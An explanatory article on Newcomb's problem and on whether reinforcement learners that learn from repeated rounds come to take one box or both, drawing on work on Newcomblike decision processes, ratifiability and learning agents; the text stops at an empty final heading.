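# Whether an agent that learns its world model from experience takes one box in repeated Newcomb problems

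## What is Newcomb's problem, and what changes when the agent must learn how the boxes behave?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the results. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The contents of the boxes do not change after that.

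The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* brought it to a wider public in July 1973. The column drew so many letters that Nozick agreed to read through them, and Gardner printed Nozick's response in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Five proposed some way of cheating, and the remaining 17 objected that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that no such predictor could exist.

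The payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out in the usual way, show where the disagreement comes from:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever choice was predicted, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. But with a good predictor, one-boxing usually pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing usually pays $1,000, a difference of $999,000 in favor of one-boxing.

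### The evidential and the causal calculation

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act on which, taken as evidence, the expected outcome is best. One-boxing is evidence that the predictor expected one-boxing, so an evidential reasoner gives the box a different chance of being full for each act. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever act the agent chooses. Then the expected payoffs are:

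One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or p exceeds 0.5005. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough, because the hidden sum is a thousand times the visible one. In general, the threshold exceeds one half by the visible sum divided by twice the hidden sum, so boxes with $1 and $10 would need a predictor that is right more than 55% of the time. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated the 0.5005 threshold themselves. Nozick pointed out that they were treating each extra dollar as worth the same as the last, and that the threshold would be different for someone who values money differently.

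Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The choice comes after the filling and cannot affect it. A causal reasoner therefore uses a single probability q that the box is full, and keeps it the same for both acts:

One box: 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every q. If the box is almost certainly empty (q = 0.01), two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000. If it is almost certainly full (q = 0.99), two-boxing is worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000. The agent does not need to know q to make this comparison, nor does it use the predictor's accuracy.

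MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two rules in nearly the same notation. With U for the payoff and D for the decision, EDT maximises E[U | D = d], the expected payoff on learning that the decision is d. CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d)]. The "do" stands for an intervention that sets the decision to d from outside and cuts it off from whatever normally produces it, such as the agent's character. The decision then gives no evidence about the agent's character, and so none about the prediction.

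Defenders of EDT point out that one-boxers almost always leave as millionaires and two-boxers almost never do. The usual causal reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can agree that it would be rational to develop a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in place.

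Nozick used a medical case to argue against relying on evidence alone. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a genetic disease, and whoever inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the man's parentage was settled long ago and his career cannot change it. But he cautioned that anyone who offers a clear case as a parallel to an unclear one must also explain why the unclear one seems less clear.

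### Where the model comes from

To do these calculations, the evidential reasoner needs to know p, and the causal reasoner needs to know that the choice has no effect on the box. The standard version of the problem gives the agent these facts. The Stanford entry states that the agent "knows all these features" of the problem, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) likewise describes an agent who knows the set-up and is ignorant only of the prediction.

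The same can hold when the agent is a learning program. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) ran such a program on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which was the best policy available. But the researchers had written the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy into the program beforehand. They note that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The result shows which choice their decision rule leads to when the problem is known, but not what an agent would learn about the boxes by itself.

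The difference between being told how the boxes work and having to learn it matters more if the dispute is about models. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), the recommendations to take one box and to take both assume incompatible Bayes nets (diagrams of which quantities depend on which) for the choice and the prediction. On this analysis, the accuracy of the prediction, the focus of most earlier debate, is irrelevant. Even if parts of the analysis are wrong, an agent that has to learn how the boxes work will choose based on the model it learns.

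According to MacDermott and colleagues, the data needed to learn the model depends on the decision theory. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar agents face the boxes, record what they choose and receive, and estimate the payoff that goes with each choice. CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts to similar agents at random and records the results. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. An agent that learns from its own play can easily keep records, but running the experiment is harder because the agent assigns the acts itself, and a good enough predictor may foresee even its random trials.

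### The repeated problem

To learn anything, the agent has to meet the boxes more than once. Each round of the repeated version runs as follows:

1. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice for this round.
2. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box or leaves it empty, according to the forecast.
3. The agent takes one box or both.
4. The agent opens the opaque box and sees what was in it.
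5. The agent receives the money as its reward, and the next round begins with fresh boxes.

Nobody explains the first two steps to the agent. It sees boxes, acts, and gets paid.

Leslie (1991) imagined a long run of this kind in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*. His narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, he has found a note in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace", naming the choice the narrator has just made and saying that Laplace had filled the box or left it empty accordingly. Leslie used the story to argue for one-boxing. However, his narrator can learn from the notes what is going on, while an agent in the bare version finds only a million dollars or an empty box.

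Both options include the opaque box, so the agent sees its contents whichever it chooses. After taking one box and finding the million, it has enough information, in principle, to work out that it could also have taken the other $1,000. Whether it draws that conclusion depends on how it learns.

The vocabulary for such agents comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. A reinforcement learner is an agent that uses the rewards that follow its choices to improve them. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on its history so far. A policy can be random, for example one-boxing with probability 0.7 and two-boxing otherwise. After each action the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the observation is a full or an empty box, and the reward is the money.

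Some reinforcement learners keep little more than a running estimate of the reward from each action. Others build a world model, which is an account of which percepts follow which actions, and plan with it. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined and that no real computer could run, is the extreme case of planning with a world model. It plans using a mixture of all computable environments, in which simpler environments get more weight.

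An agent that always took one box would never observe what happens when it takes two. Learners therefore need exploration, which is trying an action that looks worse in order to learn its effects. Often they take the action that looks best most of the time and pick another with a small probability. To compare money now with money later, learners use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each round of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a million dollars counts as $900,000 if it comes one round from now and as $810,000 if it comes in two.

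### Three kinds of predictor

How the predictor makes its prediction hardly seems to matter in a single round with a near-perfect predictor, and most statements of the problem leave it vague. In *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), for instance, the predictor relies on an examination of the participant "and perhaps knowledge of the Participant's history". The method matters a lot once an agent learns over many rounds and sometimes acts at random, so it helps to name each possibility.

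A predictor of the act forecasts the action that the agent actually takes, including the result of any randomising. One example is Leslie's Professor Laplace, whose notes are right even about choices that the narrator tried to make at random. Leslie suggests that Laplace could do this with a fast and immensely accurate computer model of the narrator and his surroundings.

A predictor of the policy responds to the agent's choice probabilities but cannot foresee which choice the agent will randomly draw. For example, it might read the agent's program, find that the agent one-boxes with probability 0.7, and fill the box with probability 0.7.

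One kind of predictor forecasts the agent's next choice from its past choices. A very simple version fills the opaque box if the agent took one box in the previous round.

Suppose that an agent tosses a fair coin in every round to decide between one box and two. The table gives its average reward after each result of the toss, for a predictor of the act that never errs, a predictor of the policy that knows the coin is fair, and a predictor from the record that goes by the previous round:

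| | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor of the act | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor of the policy | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Predictor from the record | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The coin-tosser averages $500,500 a round in every row, but the rows differ in how its earnings correlate with its acts. The lower two rows look alike, although the agent's acts have different effects in each. Each toss causes the next box to be full or empty when the agent faces the predictor from the record. Against the predictor of the policy, a single toss has no effect on any box, and the agent could change how often the box is filled only by changing its probabilities.

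Nozick saw that randomising causes difficulty, so in his version the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to base its choice on a random event. This rule works for people who might decide by flipping a coin, but it would be harsh on a learner that explores at random, which could find the box empty just because it was trying to learn.

Most work on learning agents has had to choose a different rule. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues observe in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They note that these versions fit the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on the situation and the action. They chose a predictor that forecasts the agent's policy, meaning the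 probability of each action. This does not fit the standard model, but they consider it more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities. Someone who also had the seed of its random number generator could again predict the action. Aryal and colleagues also used a predictor of the policy and allowed it to make mistakes. If the agent one-boxes with probability π and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)π + (1 − α). This equals π when α = 1. When α = 0.5, it is one half whatever the agent's policy.

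In software, such predictors need no superhuman insight because they can run the agent's own program. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that do this. One of them gives the program a copy of the agent's history with every reward set to zero, and rewards the agent only if the program would still have acted the same way.

An agent that must learn how the boxes behave plays repeated rounds with only its own actions and percepts as evidence. Nobody describes the problem to it, and it starts with no payoff table or theory of prediction. Does it learn to take one box or both, and does it come to treat its choice as the cause of the money being in the box?

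## Why does a trial-and-error learner come to take one box?

The simplest learner for the repeated problem stores two numbers. Q(one) is a running average of the money it has received after taking one box, and Q(both) is the same average for taking both. The learner does not model the predictor or where the money comes from.

After each round, the learner corrects the average for the action it took:

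Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here a is the action, r is the reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate Q(a) moves towards the newest reward. If the estimate is $500,000 and the reward is $1,000,000, then α = 0.1 moves the estimate to $550,000. If α = 1/n, where n counts how often the learner has taken that action, Q(a) is the ordinary average of all the action's rewards so far. A constant α gives recent rewards more weight. At α = 0.1, the last seven rewards for an action have just over half of the total weight.

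The learner chooses between the two actions with an ε-greedy rule. It takes the action with the higher average with probability 1 − ε, and the other with a small probability ε. Bell and colleagues describe a broad class of reinforcement learners in the same way, as a set of estimated values and a rule for choosing actions from them.

### Ten rounds against a fairly good predictor

Suppose that the learner faces a predictor of the act that is right with probability 0.9, whichever action the learner takes. The two averages then tend towards these values:

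One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

The table shows one possible run of ten rounds. Both estimates start at zero, α is 1/n, and ε is 0.2, so about two rounds in ten should be exploratory.

| Round | Action | Opaque box | Reward | Q(one) | Q(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both (tie, chosen at random) | Full (predictor wrong) | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
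| 2 | Both | Empty | $1,000 | $0 | $501,000 |
| 3 | Both | Empty | $1,000 | $0 | $334,333 |
| 4 | One (exploring) | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $334,333 |
| 5 | One | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $334,333 |
| 6 | One | Empty (predictor wrong) | $0 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 7 | One | Full | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $334,333 |
| 8 | Both (exploring) | Empty | $1,000 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 9 | One | Full | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $251,000 |
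| 10 | One | Full | $1,000,000 | $833,333 | $251,000 |

The predictor's mistake in round 1 gives two-boxing the highest reward in the game, so the learner keeps taking both boxes while the average reward for doing so falls. It discovers that one-boxing yields a million dollars only because it explores in round 4. In round 6 it takes one box and finds it empty, which costs it a million dollars, but Q(one) stays well above Q(both), so it keeps taking one box.

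Two mistakes in ten rounds is one more than this predictor makes on average. Bad luck like this can lead the learner to estimate a higher payoff for two-boxing, but seldom for long if it keeps trying both actions. The probability that two-boxing has the higher average payoff is 19% after one try of each action and about 0.5% after four tries of each.

### Sorting the rewards by action

The result depends on the update rule ignoring what the other action would have paid. Suppose another learner updated both estimates after every round, using what the action it didn't take would have paid from the same boxes. The opaque box was full in six of the ten rounds above, so this learner would end with estimates of $600,000 for taking one box and $601,000 for taking both. The gap would be exactly $1,000 after any run of rounds, however accurate the predictor, so the learner would take both boxes. In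 effect, it uses the same probability that the opaque box is full for both actions, as causal decision theory does.

The running-average learner keeps a separate average reward for each action. Q(one) averages only the rounds in which it took one box, when the opaque box was usually full, and Q(both) averages only the rounds in which it took both, when the opaque box was usually empty. Each average therefore estimates E[R | a], the expected reward given action a, which is the quantity EDT maximises. The averages reflect the correlation between the learner's actions and the contents of the opaque box, even though the learner never calculates what its choice is evidence for.

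Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argues for the general result that adopting the procedure often called the law of effect leads to EDT. Under this procedure, an agent facing a Newcomb-like problem does whatever was followed by high rewards in past problems of a similar structure. Part of its appeal is that it doesn't use counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened after another choice. Nobody can test counterfactuals, so decision theories may seem untestable too, but anyone can record which choices were followed by high rewards. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, but thinks it worth stating because people often find this description of EDT surprising and because it helps show how the simple decision rules used in AI behave in such problems.

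The proof for the running-average learner is short. It assumes that the chance of each reward depends only on the action taken in that round, that the learner takes both actions infinitely often, that α is 1/n, and that ε shrinks to zero.

1. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches the expected reward given its action. With the predictor above, the limits are $900,000 and $101,000.
2. The limits are $799,000 apart. At some point both averages come within half that distance of their limits and stay there, and from then on Q(one) is always the higher.
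3. As exploration fades, the learner takes the action with the higher average in nearly every round, so the share of rounds in which it takes one box approaches 100%.

These steps are not specific to Newcomb's problem. When the predictor's accuracy is fixed for each action, the game is an ordinary learning problem, and standard learners find the best policy in such problems. The same proof shows that if the accuracy is below 0.5005, E[R | a] is higher for taking both boxes, so the learner ends up taking both.

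A causal decision theorist can accept all of these averages. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that a two-boxer who has just asked for both boxes must expect to receive only about $1,000, since otherwise the dispute would be about how good the predictor is. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on what to expect after the choice but disagree about whether that expectation should guide it. The running-average learner has no other number to base its choice on.

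However, this result depends on the learner's rewards coming from the boxes. Oesterheld's paper compares two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent tries to maximise a score from an overseer and the predictor is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent wins. In the other, the money goes unseen into something the agent is meant to promote, and the overseer has to estimate its value from the agent's choice. An overseer who uses EDT's formula for this estimate would award $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. An overseer who uses CDT's formula and thinks the box is as likely full as empty would award $500,000 and $501,000. Oesterheld analyses a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, but the same arithmetic applies to learning. If a running-average learner received the CDT overseer's scores as its rewards, it would come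 to take both boxes.

### A test with simulated robots

In the 2019 paper, Oesterheld left it to future research which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learners. There had been at least one small experiment by then. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran two standard learners on a Newcomb problem about an underwater robot. Two oil wells are leaking, and the robot must decide whether to repair one of them without being able to communicate with a human partner who may repair the other. The robot's payoffs are all costs:

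| | Partner predicted to repair | Partner predicted not to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Repairing corresponds to taking one box. Whatever the partner does, the robot saves 1,000 by not repairing, just as a two-boxer always gains the visible $1,000. The partner's repair is worth 2,000 to the robot, which makes it the counterpart of the hidden million. If p is the probability that the prediction is correct, the expected payoffs are:

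Repair: −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p) = −4,000 + 2,000p

No repair: −3,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = −1,000 − 2,000p

Repairing is better when p is above 0.75. This threshold is much higher than the usual problem's 0.5005 because the hidden sum is only twice the visible one.

One learner kept plain averages of its payoffs. The other used SARSA, a common update rule that adds the discounted value of the learner's next choice to each reward. The settings were α = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The discounting hardly matters here because the next round is the same whatever the learner does now, so the discounted value adds the same amount to both estimates. With the boxes and the 0.9 predictor, a SARSA learner that had settled on one box would value it at about $9,000,000 and both boxes at about $8,201,000, which leaves the gap unchanged at $799,000.

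Meyer and colleagues ran each learner for 10,000 rounds at different values of p and averaged the results over 50 runs. The SARSA learner never repaired when p was near zero, always repaired when p was very high, and chose more or less at random when p was around 0.75. The learner that used plain averages behaved in the same way, but its choices were closer to those of an agent that calculated the expected payoffs directly.

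The constant α probably explains the difference between the two. At p = 0.76, the expected payoffs are −2,480 for repairing and −2,520 for not repairing, a gap of only 40, while the payoff for either action differs by 2,000 depending on the partner. An estimate that gives most of its weight to recent rounds keeps fluctuating too much to show such a small gap, but a plain average over enough rounds shows it.

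The paper's formulas fit only if p is the chance that the partner's behaviour matches the robot's, though the paper calls p "prediction accuracy" in some places and "cooperation probability" in others. If p were instead the chance that the partner repairs regardless of what the robot does, not repairing would yield 1,000 more at every value of p, and no learner should have switched to repairing at 0.75. The simulated robot therefore faced the equivalent of a predictor of its act.

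In a second simulation, the researchers used the same costs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The learners came to leave the leaks alone when each robot bore only its own costs, but they learned to repair them when each received the sum of both robots' costs. So the learners had no general leaning towards cooperation. They repaired when repairing was followed by better payoffs, whether because the partner's behaviour matched their own or because the researchers had changed the rewards.

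This is modest evidence, because the researchers built the match between the robot and its partner into the simulation, and the learners did what the average rewards imply they should. It does confirm that learners using standard rules, with ordinary settings and constant exploration, come to take one box within 10,000 rounds. The 2026 experiment by Aryal and colleagues is not a second test, because their program already had the payoff table and did not average past rewards.

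### Why the learner must try both actions, and why the predictor must foresee it

A learner that never explored could easily miss the million. If both estimates start at zero and it takes both boxes first, Q(both) is at least $1,000 from then on. The learner then takes both boxes forever, so it never gets a result that could raise Q(one) above zero. Forcing it to try each action once would not be enough either, because the predictor is wrong 10% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the learner finds an empty box the only time it takes one box, which leaves Q(one) at zero.

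Exploring lowers the learner's earnings even after it has settled on one box. With ε = 0.1, it averages $820,100 a round against the 0.9 predictor, compared with $900,000 if it always took one box. It can avoid most of this loss by exploring less and less. If it explores in round t with probability 1/t, for example, that probability falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner still tries each action infinitely often.

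The predictor must also be able to forecast these random tries. A learner that has settled on one box and plays another 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1 takes both boxes about 1,000 times, each time at random. It learns anything new about two-boxing only from those rounds. A predictor that forecasts the act with accuracy 0.9 leaves the opaque box empty in about 900 of them, which keeps Q(both) near $101,000.

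A good overall record does not guarantee this. A predictor that forecast one box every time would be right in about 9,000 of the 10,000 rounds, so its accuracy would again be 90%. But the opaque box would be full in every round, including the 1,000 in which the learner took both. *When to take one box, when to take two* therefore requires accuracy on each choice separately. The predictor must be right with the same probability R about those who take one box and about those who take two. These probabilities can come from frequencies in past rounds, which the learner's averages track. The paper contrasts this definition with a reading by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1975 took "highly accurate" to mean nearly always right overall. Such a predictor may still be poor at forecasting the rarer choice. For a learner that has settled on one box, the rarer choice is the random try of both, and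 if the predictor misses it, the learner receives $1,001,000.

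## When does a learner come to take both boxes instead?

A predictor of the policy knows how often the learner explores but cannot foresee its random tries. If the learner takes one box with probability x, this predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, using a random draw of its own. The average rewards for the two actions are then:

One box: 1,000,000x

Both boxes: 1,000,000x + 1,000

The learner takes one box with probability x and both with probability 1 − x. Its average reward per round is therefore:

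V(x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000 + 999,000x

| Probability of one-boxing (x) | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

At every x, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, but the policy's average payoff rises by $9,990 for each percentage point added to x. The best policy is therefore to take one box in every round, even though a learner following it would get $1,000 more in any single round by taking both.

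Errors by the predictor make little difference to this. If α is the predictor's accuracy, as Aryal and colleagues define it for such predictors, the policy's average payoff rises with x whenever α is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for a predictor of the act. The $1,000 gap between the two actions does not depend on α.

### Three ways to learn from the same rewards

A learner that keeps a running average for each action estimates the two middle columns of the table. If it changes its policy slowly enough for the averages to keep up, Q(both) stays about $1,000 above Q(one), and the learner takes both boxes more and more often. As x falls, the opaque box is empty more often and both averages fall, but the gap remains. The learner ends up near x = 0, earning about $1,000 a round.

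A policy-gradient learner does without averages for the actions. It adjusts x directly, in whichever direction seems to increase the reward. A standard rule of this kind, REINFORCE, makes the action just taken more probable in proportion to the reward r that followed. For a choice between two actions, it changes x in proportion to r/x after one-boxing and to −r/(1 − x) after two-boxing. The learner one-boxes with probability x, so the average change is proportional to:

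x · (1,000,000x)/x − (1 − x) · (1,000,000x + 1,000)/(1 − x) = −1,000

The true slope of V(x) is +999,000. Raising x replaces some two-boxing with one-boxing, which loses $1,000 each time, and makes the predictor fill the box more often, which gains $1,000,000 each time. REINFORCE compares actions drawn from the same policy, and the box is equally likely to be full for all of them, so its estimate of the slope includes only the loss and is too low by exactly a million.

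*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment of this kind in which a language model, Kimi K2.6, played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. It got 1 point for cooperating with a cooperator, −1 for cooperating with a defector, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 when both defected. The copy had the same weights and prompt, so it cooperated with the same probability x, but it made its own random draws. Cooperating therefore averages 2x − 1 points, defecting averages 2x, and the policy as a whole averages x. Defecting is always one point better, yet the policy that always cooperates earns the most, so this is Newcomb's problem with smaller numbers.

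The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it by the difference between its score and the group's average. In a large group where 90% of the answers cooperate, cooperators average 0.8 points and defectors 1.8, so training pushes the model towards defecting. When training converged after 70 steps, the model had learned to defect and its average reward had fallen. It was also 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. Some readers took the falling reward as a sign that the training method was broken. Others replied that the trained model would do better than the original against a fixed opponent, and that this is what such algorithms improve.

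The remaining possibility is to compare whole policies. A learner could one-box with probability 0.2 for some rounds, averaging about $200,800 a round, and then with probability 0.8, averaging about $800,200. A few dozen rounds of each would be enough to tell them apart. If it keeps comparing policies this way, it finds x = 1, always one-boxing. Oesterheld's 2018 result, that doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory, holds here too, provided that the learner credits its rewards to policies and not to single actions. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on networks that predict a policy's expected payoff from the policy itself. They write that this avoids the problem in principle, but that nobody yet knows how practical it is.

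Evolution strategies, which add random noise to a network's weights and favour the changes that score well, also come close to comparing policies. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one participant guessed that evolution strategies could reinforce one-boxing. The participant's reasoning was that copies with different weights have different values of x, and those that one-box more often also find more full boxes.

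Performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change with the deployed policy, has a similar gap between the policy a learner reaches and the best one. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods repeatedly retrain the policy, treating the environment as fixed each time, and aim for a policy that is stable but suboptimal. In Newcomb's problem, such a method would take the current chance of a full box as given, compute that two-boxing is the best response, and deploy it. At the next retraining, the box would be empty and two-boxing would still be the best response.

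### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues give a more practical example with driverless cars. Suppose a company tests two driving styles by letting a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving probably performs better. Then the company puts many careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

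To model such cases, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, it has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ below 1. But T and R also depend on the agent's policy π, so the next state is a random function T(s, a, π) and the reward is a random function R(s, a, s′, π). Both functions are defined for actions that π never takes, so two-boxing has a defined reward even if the agent never does it.

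Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and a visible sum half as large as the hidden one:

| | Box full (probability x) | Box empty (probability 1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 15 | 5 |

A policy here averages 5 + 5x, which is 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing.

The central idea in their analysis is ratifiability. Let q(a | π) be the expected reward of action a while the agent follows policy π. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest q(a | π) of any available action. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because under that policy the expected reward is 10 for taking one box and 15 for taking both. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because under it the expected reward is 0 for one box and 5 for both. A policy that mixes the two is not ratifiable, because it sometimes takes one box, which has an expected reward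 5 lower than taking both. Always two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and it earns half as much as always one-boxing, the best policy.

The name comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory. Very roughly, under this doctrine a decision is irrational if an agent who has made it should expect a different act to turn out better. Philosophers usually need causal notions to separate a decision from the act that carries it out. In Bell and colleagues' setup the two are already separate, because the policy can represent the decision and the action drawn from it can represent the act.

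### Why a settled policy must be ratifiable

Their main theorem concerns value-based learners, which choose actions by their estimated values, as the running-average learner does. It makes two assumptions:

1. The learner becomes greedy: the probability that it takes an action whose estimated value is within any given margin of the highest tends to 1.
2. If its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

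If the policy of such a learner converges, the limit must be ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. Suppose the policy settled on one action while another was better under that same policy. The learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and a greedy learner would switch to the better action, so the policy would not have converged.

The assumptions are modest. Bell and colleagues show that the estimates of Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA become accurate in this sense when the learner keeps one table entry per state and action, explores infinitely often and uses suitable step sizes. The rewards and transitions must also change continuously with the policy. They think this continuity is realistic, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code many times.

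Continuity also guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists, which the researchers say follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It does not guarantee that a learner finds one, or that the one it finds is good. In a coordination game against an opponent who draws from the same policy, both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a is ratifiable, but so are always choosing b, which yields half as much, and choosing a with probability 1/3.

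Exploration rules out one-boxing here. If a learner stops exploring, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The theorem then requires only that all the actions the limiting policy uses be equally good under that policy. Any policy that always takes the same action trivially meets this condition. A learner that settles on one box and never again tries both can therefore keep one-boxing, because it never finds out about the extra $1,000.

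Some of the test environments in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* show how much reward an agent can lose by following a ratifiable policy. These environments are more general than Newcomblike decision processes, since they can run the agent's program on any invented history and base the reward on what it does there. In one, the agent enters a room that contains a button with probability 0.25. If there is a button, the agent gets 1 point for pushing it and −1 for leaving it. If there is none, the agent's actual action doesn't affect the reward, which is −1 if the agent would have pushed a button and 1 if not.

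An agent that always pushes the button averages −0.5 points, and one that never pushes it averages 0.5. But in a room with a button, pushing is 2 points better whatever the agent's policy, so pushing is the ratifiable policy. Four standard learners all had negative averages over 100,000 steps. Q-learning scored −0.45 and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, scored −0.47. Of the two policy-gradient methods, A2C scored −0.50 and PPO scored −0.24. PPO did clearly better than always pushing, but none of the four learned to leave the button alone.

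### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also found problems in which some learners cannot settle on any policy. Their example for ε-greedy learners is Death in Damascus, a puzzle that Gibbard and Harper published in 1976. Death will visit Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and has already chosen the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. If Death predicts the agent's policy, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with probability one half. But an ε-greedy learner always gives one action probability 1 − ε, and ε shrinks towards zero. Its policy cannot converge because it can never mix the cities evenly.

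A softmax learner can randomise between actions. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is its estimate of the action's value and β is a temperature. At a high temperature the choice is nearly random, and as β falls the learner increasingly favours the action with the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature at different speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each speed, and counted a run as successful if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. The learner reliably found the right probabilities if the temperature fell slowly enough.

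Slow cooling does not always help. The researchers constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to this policy, its estimates on average push it away again, and the researchers proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

They suspect the same of a simpler game, a form of rock-paper-scissors, but could not prove it. The opponent draws its move from the learner's own policy, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the share of rounds in which it had played rock kept rising and falling, and the swings grew longer.

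### How a learner can take one box without settling on it

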